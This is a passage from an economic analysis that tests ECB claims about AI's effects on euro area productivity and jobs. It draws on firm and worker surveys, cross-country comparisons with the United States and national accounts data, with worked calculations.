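The same doubt applies in reverse to the firms that hired, because they may have been growing already. ECB economists have published several comparisons of significant AI users with non-users, using different controls, which allows a rough test of how much this matters. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), a short article in the ECB's Economic Bulletin, includes one of these comparisons.

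| Outcome | Controls | Gap between significant users and non-users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers rose in the last quarter | None | 25 points | Ferrando and colleagues, longer study |
| Same | Size, sector, country | 21 points | Ferrando and colleagues, longer study |
| Same | Also age, turnover, investment, profitability, outlook | About 4 points | Lebastard and Sondermann |
| Expected growth in staff over 12 months | None | 2.2 points | Ferrando and colleagues, Bulletin article |
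| Same | Size, sector, country | 1.3 points | Ferrando and colleagues, Bulletin article |
| Same | Also recent turnover and investment | 1.1 points, imprecise | Ferrando and colleagues, longer study |

The 25-point figure is a difference in net shares, where a net share is the share of firms reporting a rise minus the share reporting a fall. The methods in the other rows also differ somewhat, so the controls may not explain the whole drop from 21 points to 4. Even so, most of the hiring advantage disappears among firms whose business was doing equally well.

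The interpretation depends on why business was good. If AI helped a firm win customers, controlling for turnover removes part of AI's real effect, and 4 points is too low. If the firm was growing anyway when it bought AI, 21 points is far too high and even the 4 may be partly spurious. The June 2025 round gives some support to the second explanation. Firms that had recently raised their overall investment, or planned to, were more likely to have invested in AI. Young firms, which often expand quickly, were also about twice as likely as older ones to be significant users of AI.

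Each round surveyed firms at a single point in time, so neither can separate the two explanations. Doing so would require data on the same firms before and after they adopted AI, or something like the American instrument in the BIS and EIB study.

The survey also relies on managers' answers. This matters little for staff numbers, which managers know, but more for forecasts, because managers who are enthusiastic about AI may also be optimistic about their business. Managers may also not know how much their staff use free AI tools, which workers can report more directly.

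### Whether AI users are more productive

SAFE doesn't ask firms about productivity. Ferrando and colleagues therefore constructed a measure from the questions on turnover and employees, which they describe in a box in their longer study. If turnover rose and the number of employees did not, turnover per employee must have gone up. Applying the same logic to every combination of answers gives nine cases:

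| | Employees fell | Employees unchanged | Employees rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turnover rose** | More productive | More productive | Unclear |
| **Turnover unchanged** | More productive | Unclear | Not more productive |
| **Turnover fell** | Unclear | Not more productive | Not more productive |

The study dropped the three unclear cases, then compared firms at each level of AI use with non-users of similar size in the same sector and country. Across all firms, it found no statistically significant difference in productivity.

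Among firms in information and communications technology (ICT) and in research and development, however, AI users were more likely than non-users to report rising productivity over the past three months. They were also more likely to expect a rise over the next three, but that result was statistically significant only for firms that used AI heavily. The paper concludes that AI helps most where firms already have the necessary skills, data and organisation.

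That is plausible, and it fits other research the paper cites, including a French study that found a productivity advantage for firms that developed their own AI but not for firms that bought it. But firms that had only experimented with AI were as likely to report a recent gain as firms that used it heavily. The paper interprets this as a sign that the first step of adoption may matter most. The same pattern would also appear if AI made no difference and the non-users were simply weak firms. Only 9% of firms in these sectors did not use AI at all, and a technology company that had not tried a chatbot by December 2025 was probably unusual in other ways.

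The overall result of no difference is not strong evidence against a productivity gain either, because the measure is crude:

- It registers only changes that a manager would report as a rise or a fall. If AI raised a firm's productivity by 4% over two years, that would be about half a per cent a quarter, and many managers would call their turnover unchanged.
- It drops firms in which turnover and staff both rose. Significant users reported growth in both more often than other firms did, so the measure discards many of the firms that matter most.
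- It uses turnover in euros, so a firm that only raised its prices can appear more productive.

Ferrando and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. First, the share of firms it classed as more productive fell to 21% in 2020, when euro area productivity slumped, and reached 43% in the recovery year of 2022. This shows that the measure picks up large swings in the economy. Second, they matched firms to their accounts for 2014–22 and found that those classed as more productive had higher value added per employee. This is weaker evidence, because it compares levels of productivity and the measure is supposed to detect changes. Neither check shows that the measure could detect an effect as small as 4%.

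The hiring result is the best evidence in SAFE against job losses, but it is also, if anything, evidence against an immediate rise in productivity. Intensive users were more likely to add staff than comparable firms with similar changes in turnover. If turnover at two firms grows equally and one of them hires more people, that firm's turnover per employee grows more slowly. This may be temporary, as firms often need extra people while they introduce a new technology and benefit from it later.

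### The appeal to "our surveys"

By the time Lagarde spoke on 26 February, the ECB had published the basic results of both AI rounds. They covered how many firms used AI and why, what held others back, and how much firms invested or planned to invest, but included no estimate of AI's effect on productivity or employment. She may have seen Lebastard and Sondermann's results before publication, but Ferrando and colleagues' longer study came out only in the summer. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* covered it on 3 August.

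The ECB's survey of firms, SAFE, supports Lagarde's claim about employment but gives very little support to her claim about productivity. A week after the hearing, two ECB economists reported that firms using AI were not cutting staff overall, and Ferrando and colleagues later also found no evidence of overall cuts. When ECB economists first used SAFE to test the productivity claim, they found a gain only in a few technology-intensive sectors, though their measure might have missed a modest gain elsewhere. If Lagarde meant that SAFE showed AI raising productivity across the economy, she was wrong about the survey.

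Her statement that Europe was "equally benefiting" goes further beyond the data, because SAFE includes no American firms. The nearest support is a separate survey by Yotzov and co-authors, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, in which about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. That matches the euro area figure and suggests that use is about equally common. But Ferrando and colleagues report that digital investment, a broader category than AI, made up about 13% of total investment in the euro area in 2025, against 27% in the United States.

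Widespread use is also weak evidence of benefit, since firms may adopt AI because others do. In an experiment within the December round, the ECB asked firms what share of their domestic competitors had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and the average guess across the sample was 18 percentage points below the true figure. The ECB then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure, which gave them no new information about whether AI worked. Those firms planned an AI share of investment almost 2 percentage points higher than the other half did.

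### The claim about smaller firms

Lagarde said that Europe was benefiting "including in the SME sector". SAFE is useful for testing this because most of the firms it surveys are SMEs. About 65% of SMEs use AI, compared with 87% of large firms, and the share of significant users is 7–8% in every size class. The positive link between AI and hiring also comes from small firms.

SMEs expected to devote 9% of their investment over the following year to AI, and large firms 10%. Among significant users of AI, the share was higher for SMEs (21%) than for large firms (17%), a result Lane cited in March. But only about one SME in fourteen is a significant user. Ferrando and colleagues calculated that 22% of SMEs planned any AI investment in the coming year, and that these firms account for only around 5% of euro area employment.

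None of these figures measures a gain in productivity. Ferrando and colleagues did not publish a separate estimate of AI's link with productivity in SMEs, and the BIS and EIB study found the largest gains in medium-sized and large firms. Lagarde was right if she meant that SMEs were adopting AI. She could also cite the BIS and EIB study as evidence of a productivity gain in medium-sized firms. But she had no good evidence, from SAFE or elsewhere, of a gain in small firms, which make up most of the SME sector.

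### What firms expect to happen next

Lebastard and Sondermann also compared firms' hiring plans for the year ahead. They found no marked difference between firms that already used or invested in AI and firms that did not. Firms that planned to invest in AI were more likely to expect their workforce to grow, even after the authors accounted for their other investment plans. The authors warned that these findings could change over a longer period, since AI had not yet transformed how most firms produce.

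The ECB asked firms about AI again between 21 May and 26 June 2026. The questions covered planned investment and its financing rather than current use, so the answers do not update the comparison between users and non-users. In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026) for the second quarter, 49% of firms planned to buy AI tools within a year, 46% planned to train staff and 12% planned to hire AI specialists. Lebastard and Sondermann had suggested that firms were hiring partly to develop and run AI, but these plans suggest that most firms would rather train their existing staff. Firms overall expected their workforce to grow by an average of 1.0% over the next 12 months, the same as in December.

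German firms were gloomier when asked about a longer period. In 2025 the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, asked them how AI would affect their staff numbers within five years. *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025) reports that 27.1% expected cuts, 5.2% expected extra jobs and two thirds expected no change. In industry, 37.3% expected cuts. ifo's president, Clemens Fuest, said it would take a few years for AI to measurably affect the labour market.

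Firms that expected job cuts put them at around 8% on average. If those firms are of typical size, the cuts come to about 2.2% of all jobs over five years (27.1% of 8%), or a little over 0.4% a year, before counting the jobs that other firms add. Employers could make cuts of that size largely by not replacing people who leave. The total would be higher if the firms that expect cuts are larger than average, which is possible because many are in industry.

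Expectations of job losses seem to have spread quickly. In an ifo Institute (2023) survey of German personnel managers, only 13% thought AI would reduce staff numbers within five years, and 84% expected no effect on personnel planning. The two surveys had different respondents, so the apparent doubling is only a rough guide. By August 2026, the concern extended to pay. An automated summary in the OECD's *German Companies Anticipate AI-Driven Wage Declines* (2026) describes ifo surveys in which firms using AI expected it to lower wages, especially for staff with less than five years' experience.

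Firms also expect AI to increase their sales. In late 2024 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked firms that expected to use AI how much it would add to their sales over five years. The average answer was 7.2%, according to the bank's *Results of previous surveys*. A firm that sold 7.2% more with 8% fewer staff would raise its sales per employee by about 16.5%, roughly four times the gain in the BIS and EIB study. But not every firm can achieve this, because some of the extra sales would come from competitors.

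## How much time workers say AI saves

The ECB also asks workers about AI in its Consumer Expectations Survey. *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Dias da Silva, Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), published on 26 August, six months after the hearing, reports that the median user saved three hours a week. It estimates the saving for the whole economy at about 3.8% of working hours.

If workers turned all of that time into output, the gain would be more than three times what the BIS and EIB study implies for the whole economy, even assuming that no firm had used AI before 2019. But much of the saved time probably doesn't become output. A comparable survey in seven countries found that AI saved the average worker less time in Europe than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Lagarde's statement that Europe was "equally benefiting".

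### Who uses AI at work

The share of workers who used AI in their jobs rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The Cyprus Mail reported that 61% of highly educated workers used AI, compared with 37% of those with less education. *El BCE desmonta el miedo* (Puga, 2026) gives just over 60% for people aged 18 to 34 and 40% for those aged 55 to 74. Men use it slightly more than women. But among people who use AI, all of these groups average between 2.5 and 2.9 days of use a week.

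The 52% includes occasional users. The ECB's *AI, jobs and prices* (2026), a second blog post from 27 November, focused on regular use. In August, 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). Respondents expected 46% of the people in their sector to use AI within five years, less than the 52% of workers who said they already did. Workers may underestimate how common AI has become, much as managers in SAFE underestimated their competitors' investment.

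Among non-users, 41% were not interested in AI and about a third said it was irrelevant to their current tasks. Others preferred their usual methods, doubted AI's accuracy or had no access to it through their employer.

### From three hours a week to 3.8% of working time

Dias da Silva and his co-authors got from the median user to the whole economy in three steps, in a passage that Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* reproduces:

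1. The median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. This implies a working week of about 39 hours.
2. Only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it. Everyone else saves nothing.
3. Multiplying 7.7% by 48.8% gives 3.8%.

The calculation's main weakness is that it uses the median, so 3.8% probably understates the total time workers reported saving. If five users save 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours, multiplying the median by five gives 15 hours, but they save 30 in total. The ECB's answers have a similar shape, with moderate savings for most users and very large ones for a few. On the other hand, a few people who wildly exaggerate could raise an average much more than a median.

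Much of the total time saved comes from programming. People who used AI to write or debug code reported saving almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it for this. If each of them saved eight hours, the average across all workers would be 0.64 hours a week, over two fifths of the 1.5 hours that 3.8% represents. That fraction is rough, because it may mix an average with a median. Still, it fits with SAFE, where AI users reported rising productivity more often than non-users only in technology and research firms. Using AI to analyse data or automate routine tasks also saved a lot of time. Using it to search for information or to write, which are among the most common uses, saved much less.

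The 3.8%, like the 4% in the BIS and EIB study, is a level rather than a yearly growth rate. It compares 2026 with a world in which nobody used AI at work. The share of workers using AI rose from 41% to 52% within a year. If the saving per user stayed the same, that rise added about 0.8 percentage points to the time saved. ECB research puts AI's contribution to euro area productivity growth at about 0.35 percentage points a year, the Cyprus Mail reported, and other estimates for a ten-year period run from 0.1 to 3.4 points. At 0.35 points a year, the euro area would need almost eleven years to gain 3.8%. Either that estimate is too low, or much of the time workers report saving never becomes output.

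### Whether workers turn saved time into output

If AI saves the bookkeeper from the invented firm three hours a week, her output rises if she uses them to prepare more accounts, but not if she has no more to prepare and tidies her files instead. If she goes home three hours early, her output per hour worked rises but her output per week does not. The ECB economists made the more general point that workers must turn the freed hours into extra output and the employer must be able to use the extra capacity.

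In the ECB's June 2026 round, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). If 52% of workers use AI and 48.8% save time with it, about 94% of users save time. This rough comparison suggests that a large group of users save time without getting more done.

Counting only the users who completed more work gives a smaller figure for the economy:

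52% of workers × 56% of users × 7.7% of working time = 2.2%

This assumes that those users saved the typical amount of time and turned all of it into output. They may have saved more than other users, which would raise the figure, or used only part of the time productively, which would lower it. But 2.2% is a more cautious starting point than 3.8%.

Users who completed no more work most often blamed the time they spent reviewing AI's output. Some said that AI suited their work badly or that they found it hard to keep control of the process. Among those who completed more, 62% mentioned help with information and 51% lower effort.

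The ECB economists nevertheless thought official productivity figures might already reflect part of the gain, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026).

### Whether workers remember correctly and quality holds

Workers can't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, so they have to guess, and some may overestimate the time they save. In the August post, 48.8% of workers said they used AI and saved time in a typical week, but in the November post only 44% used AI at least weekly. This suggests that at least about a tenth of those who reported a weekly saving used AI less than weekly. The figures may come from different months and age groups, though, so the discrepancy is only weak evidence of overestimation.

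For *Mind the Gap*, a paper comparing Europe with the United States, Bick and colleagues asked AI users in seven countries how many more hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without generative AI. On average, users spent 3.19 hours a week with AI and reported saving 1.92 hours, or 0.6 hours for each hour of use. The paper compares these answers with eight studies of particular jobs, most of them experiments, in which productivity rose by between 5% and 96%, with an average of 31%.

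They concluded that the survey and the experiments broadly agree. But the survey's gain of 60% for each hour of use is almost twice the experimental average of 31%. At the lower rate, the same users would have saved only about one hour a week. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because experiments usually time a whole task and the survey counted only the time people spent with AI. The comparison makes wild exaggeration unlikely, but true savings could still be about half of what workers report.

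The estimate could be too low or too high because it leaves out changes in the quality of work. In the ECB's June round, 47% of users said AI had improved the quality of their work. But if a worker drafts a report two hours faster and a colleague then spends two hours correcting it, the worker will report a saving even though the firm has saved no time. The ECB did not ask how long people spent checking AI output. In an experiment that Bick and colleagues reviewed, consultants with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did better work on tasks the model could handle and worse work on tasks it couldn't.

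### What workers expect for their jobs

Dias da Silva and Weißler wrote in *AI adoption and employment prospects* (2025) that some workers feared losing their jobs to AI but most did not. The share of workers with a positive view of AI has since fallen slightly, from 43% to 41% in a year, even as its use spread. *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that in June 2026, respondents were more likely to expect AI to increase their risk of losing their job over the next year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities.

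These fears are weak evidence of whether dismissals have happened. Workers who disliked AI were also gloomier about the economy, unemployment and their own incomes, so part of their worry about AI may be worry about the labour market in general.

### How far Europe trails the United States

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues put the same questions to workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They used a commercial online panel to survey about 5,000 people in each country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026, then weighted the answers to match each country's workforce.

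| | United States | Six European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI, early 2026 | 43% | 32% on average, from 26% (Italy) to 36% (United Kingdom) |
| Share of all working hours spent using it, early 2026 | 5.2% | About half the US share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands; less than a third in Germany, France and Italy |
| Working time saved per user, both rounds | 6.1% | As low as 4.8% |
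| Working time saved per worker, counting non-users as zero | 2.3% | 1.4% on average, from 1.0% (France) to 1.8% (United Kingdom) |

The euro area probably trails by more than the European average suggests. That average includes the United Kingdom and Sweden, which do not use the euro. Germany, France and Italy, the euro area's three largest economies, have the lowest adoption. Use also grew more slowly in those three countries, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points between the two rounds, compared with 3.6 points in the United States.

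These results are hard to reconcile with the ECB's. Bick and colleagues found that about a third of European workers were using AI at the start of 2026, while the ECB found that about half of euro area workers were using it later that year. Bick and colleagues asked specifically about generative AI and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, so they may have missed workers who use other kinds. The ECB's figure is also more recent. Neither difference obviously explains the 20-point gap. The estimate of total time saved also depends heavily on the survey, with workers' answers implying a saving of 3.8% of working time in the ECB's survey and 1.0% to 1.8% in the European countries covered by *Mind the Gap*.

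Some of that difference comes from how large savings were counted. Bick and colleagues counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, so a programmer who saved eight hours counted as saving five, which makes their averages conservative. Typical answers differ less than the totals suggest, because the median user in *Mind the Gap* reported saving two or three hours.

### Why fewer Europeans use AI

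Price is not the reason, since ChatGPT's standard subscription costs about the same on both sides of the Atlantic and free versions are available in all seven countries.

Bick and colleagues first tested whether Europe simply has fewer of the workers who use AI most. They used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method for splitting a gap between two groups into a part due to their make-up and a remainder. In simplified form, for each type of worker:

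part of the gap due to make-up = (share of workforce in Europe − share in the US) × US adoption rate for that type

A country's AI adoption rate depends on its mix of jobs and on the share of workers in each kind of job who use AI. In an invented example, 60% of American workers have office jobs and 40% have manual ones. If 60% of the office workers and 20% of the manual workers use AI, overall adoption is 44%. In a European country, half of workers have office jobs, half have manual ones, and 32% of all workers use AI. If workers in each kind of job used AI at the American rate, overall adoption would be 40%. The different mix of jobs therefore accounts for 4 points of the 12-point gap, and lower AI use among Europeans in the same kind of job accounts for the other 8.

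The actual gap in adoption rates averaged 10.9 points, and differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 of those points. Jobs and firms accounted for about twice as much of the gap as workers' personal characteristics. Sweden would have nearly the same adoption rate as the United States if it had the same mix of workers, jobs and firms, while the United Kingdom would fall further behind.

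The analysis accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries, and 67% in the United Kingdom, once it includes whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those whose employer encouraged them used AI, compared with 10% of those whose employer did not. In the United States, 42% of employees received both encouragement and tools from their employer, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. But employers presumably encourage AI most where it is most useful, so this does not prove that French firms could reach American adoption rates by promoting it harder.

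Training made no difference to AI use once encouragement and tools were taken into account. The ECB economists, however, recommended more training, and about half of the workers they surveyed thought they would be more likely to take up AI if they had more training and a clearer idea of what it could do for them. Both findings can be true, because people are often wrong about what would persuade them. Training could also make existing users more productive without creating new ones, as the BIS and EIB study suggests.

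### AI adoption and productivity by industry

Hours saved remain a matter of opinion, so Bick and colleagues also looked at official statistics for individual industries in 29 European countries. They estimated this equation for each country and industry:

annual growth in output per worker = β × share of firms using AI in 2025 + country effect + industry effect + error

The country and industry effects are fixed effects, like those in the BIS and EIB study. A β of 0.1 means that industries with 10 points more adoption grew one point a year faster.

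| Period | β in the main estimate | β when leaving out extreme values, utilities or both |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.025, not significant | 0.010 to 0.022, not significant |
| 2019–2024 | 0.100 | 0.048 to 0.074, mostly not significant |
| 2022–2024 | 0.259 | 0.108 to 0.146 |

Over each of the two later periods, 10 percentage points more adoption was associated with roughly 2 to 5 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth. The equivalent US figures were 3.7 points for 2019–2025 and 2.9 points for 2022–2025, but these had to be based on workers' adoption rates and a simpler method.

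The paper does not call the link causal, and the size of the link is a strong reason not to. In 2022–2024, productivity in an industry rose by 2.2% to 5.2% when 10 more firms in every hundred adopted AI. If AI were the only cause and adopters were of average size, each adopter would have gained 22% to 52%. The BIS and EIB study put the gain at 4%. Adopters are larger than average, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. More likely, the industries that adopted AI also benefited from something else. There was no link in 2015–2019, so it is less likely that these industries had always grown fast, but they could still have gained from a later change, such as the move to remote work and online sales in the pandemic.

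The same method found no clear link between AI adoption and employment, which is fairly weak support for Lagarde's claim about redundancies. For 2019–2025, 10 points more adoption was associated with 1.7% to 2.6% lower employment, though chance could explain this. For 2015–2019, the main estimate was positive and statistically significant, so industries that now use AI heavily had been adding jobs faster than others. That advantage has since disappeared. The paper did not test whether the change was significant, and it could have causes other than AI, but it is worth following as newer data arrive.

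### What can be true of "equally benefiting"

Lagarde's statement is defensible if it refers to people who already use AI. The average American user reported saving about 2.4 hours in a 40-hour week, and users in the lowest-ranked European country reported saving about 1.9. The link between adoption and industry productivity is also similar in size on both continents. A European office that adopts AI may well gain nearly as much as an American one.

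Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the time saved in a 40-hour week was about 55 minutes in the United States and 34 minutes in the six European countries. Most of the difference arose because a larger share of American workers used AI. Use was also higher among American firms, 7% of which used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, compared with 4% of EU firms. Lagarde later acknowledged that Europe was lagging in AI investment, The Next Web (2026) reported at the start of July.

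*Mind the Gap* appeared in April 2026, after the hearing, and its last survey ended in early February. Europe may have caught up somewhat since. Bazoge (2026) headlined an article on the ECB's November figures *Dans la zone euro, une adoption plus rapide de l’IA qu’aux États-Unis* ("In the euro area, faster adoption of AI than in the United States"). But faster growth from a lower starting point would not necessarily mean that use is now equal. Nor is it safe to compare the ECB's figure of 44% weekly users with an American figure from another survey, since two surveys of Europe alone differ by 20 points.

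## Whether the gain shows in euro area productivity figures

If euro area workers used all the time they say AI saves them to produce more, the economy's output would rise by nearly 4% with no increase in hours worked. A gain that large should leave some trace in the national accounts, which record an economy's total output and the labour used to produce it. The accounts do show a recovery in productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output per person employed was about 0.9% higher than a year earlier, slightly above the average growth rate before the pandemic. But several forces unrelated to AI can move that figure by as much or more.

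### Output per person and per hour since 2023

In the two decades before the pandemic, euro area output per person employed grew by roughly 0.6% a year. Output per hour worked grew faster, by nearly 1% a year, because average working hours were falling.

Productivity growth was then weak just as generative AI began to spread. In 2023 output grew by about 0.5% and employment by almost 1.5%, so output per worker fell by about 1%. In 2024 both grew by around 1%, and productivity hardly changed. In September 2025, ECB staff projected that productivity growth would recover (ECB, 2025).

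Productivity growth was already positive in the third quarter of 2025, when output per person rose by 0.7% over the year, according to *GDP up by 0.3% and employment up by 0.2%* from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Hours worked rose by 0.8%, EFA News reported. For later quarters, subtracting growth in employment or hours from growth in gross domestic product (GDP) gives a close estimate of productivity growth. The figures are in Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026), from September, and *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), from 7 December.

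| Change on a year earlier, % | GDP | People employed | Hours worked | Output per person | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025, first estimate | 1.4 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Q2 2026 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Rounding alone could make the figures calculated by subtraction wrong by 0.1 percentage points either way. Output per person grew by an average of just under 0.6% over the first three quarters of 2026, about the same as before the pandemic. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, December 2025* (2025) assumed faster productivity growth, "just slightly below 1%", over the following few years.

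Figures look better for the whole EU, where output per person rose by 0.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.9% in the second, according to The Brussels Times' *EU labour productivity rises, but gaps widen across member states* (2026). Second-quarter results ranged from a rise of 4.5% in Slovenia to a fall of 1.0% in Ireland. Output per person fell by 0.4% in Italy, where more workers were using AI than a year before.

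### How Irish accounts distort the total

The slump and recovery in the table come mostly from Ireland. Large American technology and drug companies keep patents, software and other assets in Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets counts towards Irish GDP even when the work happens elsewhere. A change in one company's arrangements can therefore move Irish GDP.

Eurostat reported that Irish GDP fell by 7.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then rose by 10.7% and 5.9% in the next two quarters. Irish employment moved by less than 1% in each of those quarters. Changes in how people worked could not have produced such large swings in output per worker.

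Ireland produces about 4% of euro area GDP, which is enough to affect the total. To remove it, subtract 4% of Irish growth from euro area growth and divide by the remaining 96%. In the first quarter of 2026, Irish GDP was 13.2% lower than a year earlier:

(0.6 + 0.04 × 13.2) ÷ 0.96 = 1.2% growth in GDP without Ireland

Employment outside Ireland grew by about 0.5%, so output per person grew by about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. The same calculation for the four quarters from the end of 2025 gives roughly 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 0.8%. Productivity outside Ireland was growing steadily, and perhaps slightly faster over time, though the 0.2-point increase in the growth rate could be rounding error.

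The distortion goes back to at least early 2025. The ECB attributed some of the volatility in euro area growth in that period to Irish data and to companies rushing goods to America ahead of higher tariffs.

### What growth accounting can and cannot separate

Economists break down growth in output per hour with a fuller version of the formula for a single firm:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + *a* × growth in capital per hour + (1 − *a*) × growth in labour quality

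Here *a* is capital's share of income, about one third, and labour quality rises when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced. Statisticians calculate the other terms and treat whatever growth remains as total factor productivity.

Suppose output per hour grows by 0.8%, capital per hour by 0.9% and labour quality by 0.3%. Capital contributes 0.3 points and labour quality 0.2, which leaves 0.3 points for total factor productivity. AI could contribute to all three. Servers and purchased software add to capital, training adds to labour quality, and total factor productivity includes the benefit of a free chatbot, along with every error in measuring the other terms.

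The formula offers a partial check on Lagarde's remark that massive investment was leading to higher productivity. If that was happening through capital deepening, capital per hour worked should have been growing faster than usual. Lane reported that digital investment in the euro area was just over 60% higher in 2025 than in 2014, while digital investment in the United States had more than doubled. But total euro area investment was only 0.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Digital spending, about an eighth of the total, could have grown quickly while spending on construction and machinery fell, but the overall figure shows no sign of an investment boom.

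AI's effect on GDP also depends on who supplies it. If a Spanish law firm pays an American company €1,000 for AI and bills its clients an extra €3,000 as a result, Spanish GDP rises by €2,000, because GDP excludes the imported service. European productivity figures therefore leave out part of what European users gain.

### Larger influences on the same figures

Productivity usually falls in a downturn because employers keep staff they don't currently need. A factory with 100 workers may keep all of them when orders drop by 5%, since finding replacements later would be expensive. Output per worker falls by 5%, then rises by 5.3% when the orders return, though nobody has learned to work faster. The same effect probably explains part of the productivity recovery since 2025, because euro area employers had added staff in 2023 and 2024 while output grew slowly.

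In the latest quarter, the third of 2026, GDP grew by 0.4% while employment did not change. Firms' additions to their stocks of goods contributed 0.4 percentage points to that growth, more than household and government spending combined, while trade subtracted 0.2 points. Firms cannot keep adding to stocks indefinitely, so some of the quarter's productivity growth may reverse.

Average productivity can also change when work moves between sectors. In an economy where half of all hours are worked in hotels, at €25 of output an hour, and half in software, at €75, average output is €50 an hour. If one hour in every hundred moves from hotels to software, the average rises to €50.50, a gain of 1%, even though neither sector has become more productive. Conversely, if AI made a software company more efficient and the people it no longer needed found work in hotels, the national figure could fall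 even as the company's productivity rose.

Revisions are another problem. Eurostat first estimated that GDP grew 1.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but by September 2026 its estimate was 1.2%. Bulgaria joined the euro between the two estimates, but its economy was growing faster than average, so its entry cannot explain the reduction. If the employment figures were not revised, estimated productivity growth fell from 0.7% to about 0.5%. Irish estimates change faster. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area and by 0.5%* (2026), from 30 October, put Irish growth in the year to the third quarter at 3.6%. Less than six weeks later, the estimate was 4.9%.

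Suppose that non-financial businesses produce 60% of euro area output and that AI adoption among them rises by 25 percentage points over five years. If each adopter's productivity rises by 4%, as in the BIS and EIB study, euro area productivity would rise by 0.6% in total (0.60 × 0.25 × 4%). That is 0.12 points a year, which can be smaller than a single revision to the productivity figures.

### Three statements from the ECB in four months

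Lagarde gave more cautious assessments both before and after her February remark. In Bratislava on 24 November 2025, she recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. She applied it to AI, whose aggregate impact she called "still barely visible in the data".

On 23 March 2026, less than a month after the hearing, the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, concluded that AI's aggregate effects on productivity, employment and inflation "remain limited and uncertain at this stage". He contrasted this with encouraging results from particular workplaces. In one experiment, people with ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks in 40% less time. In another study, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

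No improvement in the official figures explains Lagarde's firmer language in February. Growth in output per person was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 and, on current estimates, 0.5% in the fourth. But new research on firms had appeared in January, in the BIS and EIB study. Her remark is consistent with the other two if she meant that AI was raising productivity in firms that used it.

The claim is harder to defend for the euro area as a whole. AI could be adding a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity. Lagarde said "what we are seeing", but nobody could see an effect that small in the national accounts. The ECB could only infer it from studies of firms.

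### Why productivity may fall before it rises

In Bratislava, Lagarde argued that new technologies bring disruption first and broad gains much later. The gains from electricity took around thirty years to show clearly across the economy, because power companies had to build grids and manufacturers had to redesign their factories. Lane cited a more formal version of the argument, the productivity J-curve, from a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. On this curve, measured productivity dips, then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

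The dip comes from how national accounts treat investment. A firm that adopts AI seriously has to sort its data, retrain staff and redesign jobs. This work has lasting value, as a new warehouse does, but statisticians count the warehouse as output and mostly don't count the reorganisation. They still count the hours staff spend on it as labour, so measured output per hour falls while the firm is investing and rises later when the investment pays off.

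An invented firm that normally produces 100 units illustrates this. Its total hours never change.

| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Gain in the remaining hours | Units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | None | 95 |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 97.9 |
| 3 | None | 6% | 106 |

Measured productivity falls 5% in year 1, even though the firm is building something useful. It grows 8.3% in year 3, but this exaggerates the improvement because much of it comes from staff returning to their normal work. An observer who looked at only one of these years would conclude that AI had failed or expect far too much of it.

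The extra hiring by intensive AI users in SAFE fits this account. But the dip is unlikely to conceal a large gain in the euro area so far, because only about 7% of firms used AI significantly at the end of 2025. If those firms employed 7% of all workers and spent 5% of their hours on reorganisation, the uncounted work would be 0.35% of euro area hours. That would lower measured productivity by the same amount once, rather than every year.

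The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Flat productivity could mean that gains are on their way or that the technology doesn't do much, and the theory alone doesn't specify when gains must appear. Lagarde thought AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on existing devices and people can use it in ordinary language. These features speed up adoption, but they do less to shorten the reorganisation that causes the dip.

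### The ECB's ten-year scenarios

In his March speech, Lane also presented ECB staff estimates of what AI could add to total factor productivity over the next decade. The estimated gain is around 0.2 percentage points a year if adoption is slow, as with earlier technologies, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it is fast. In December, ECB Vice-President Vujčić gave the same range for fast adoption.

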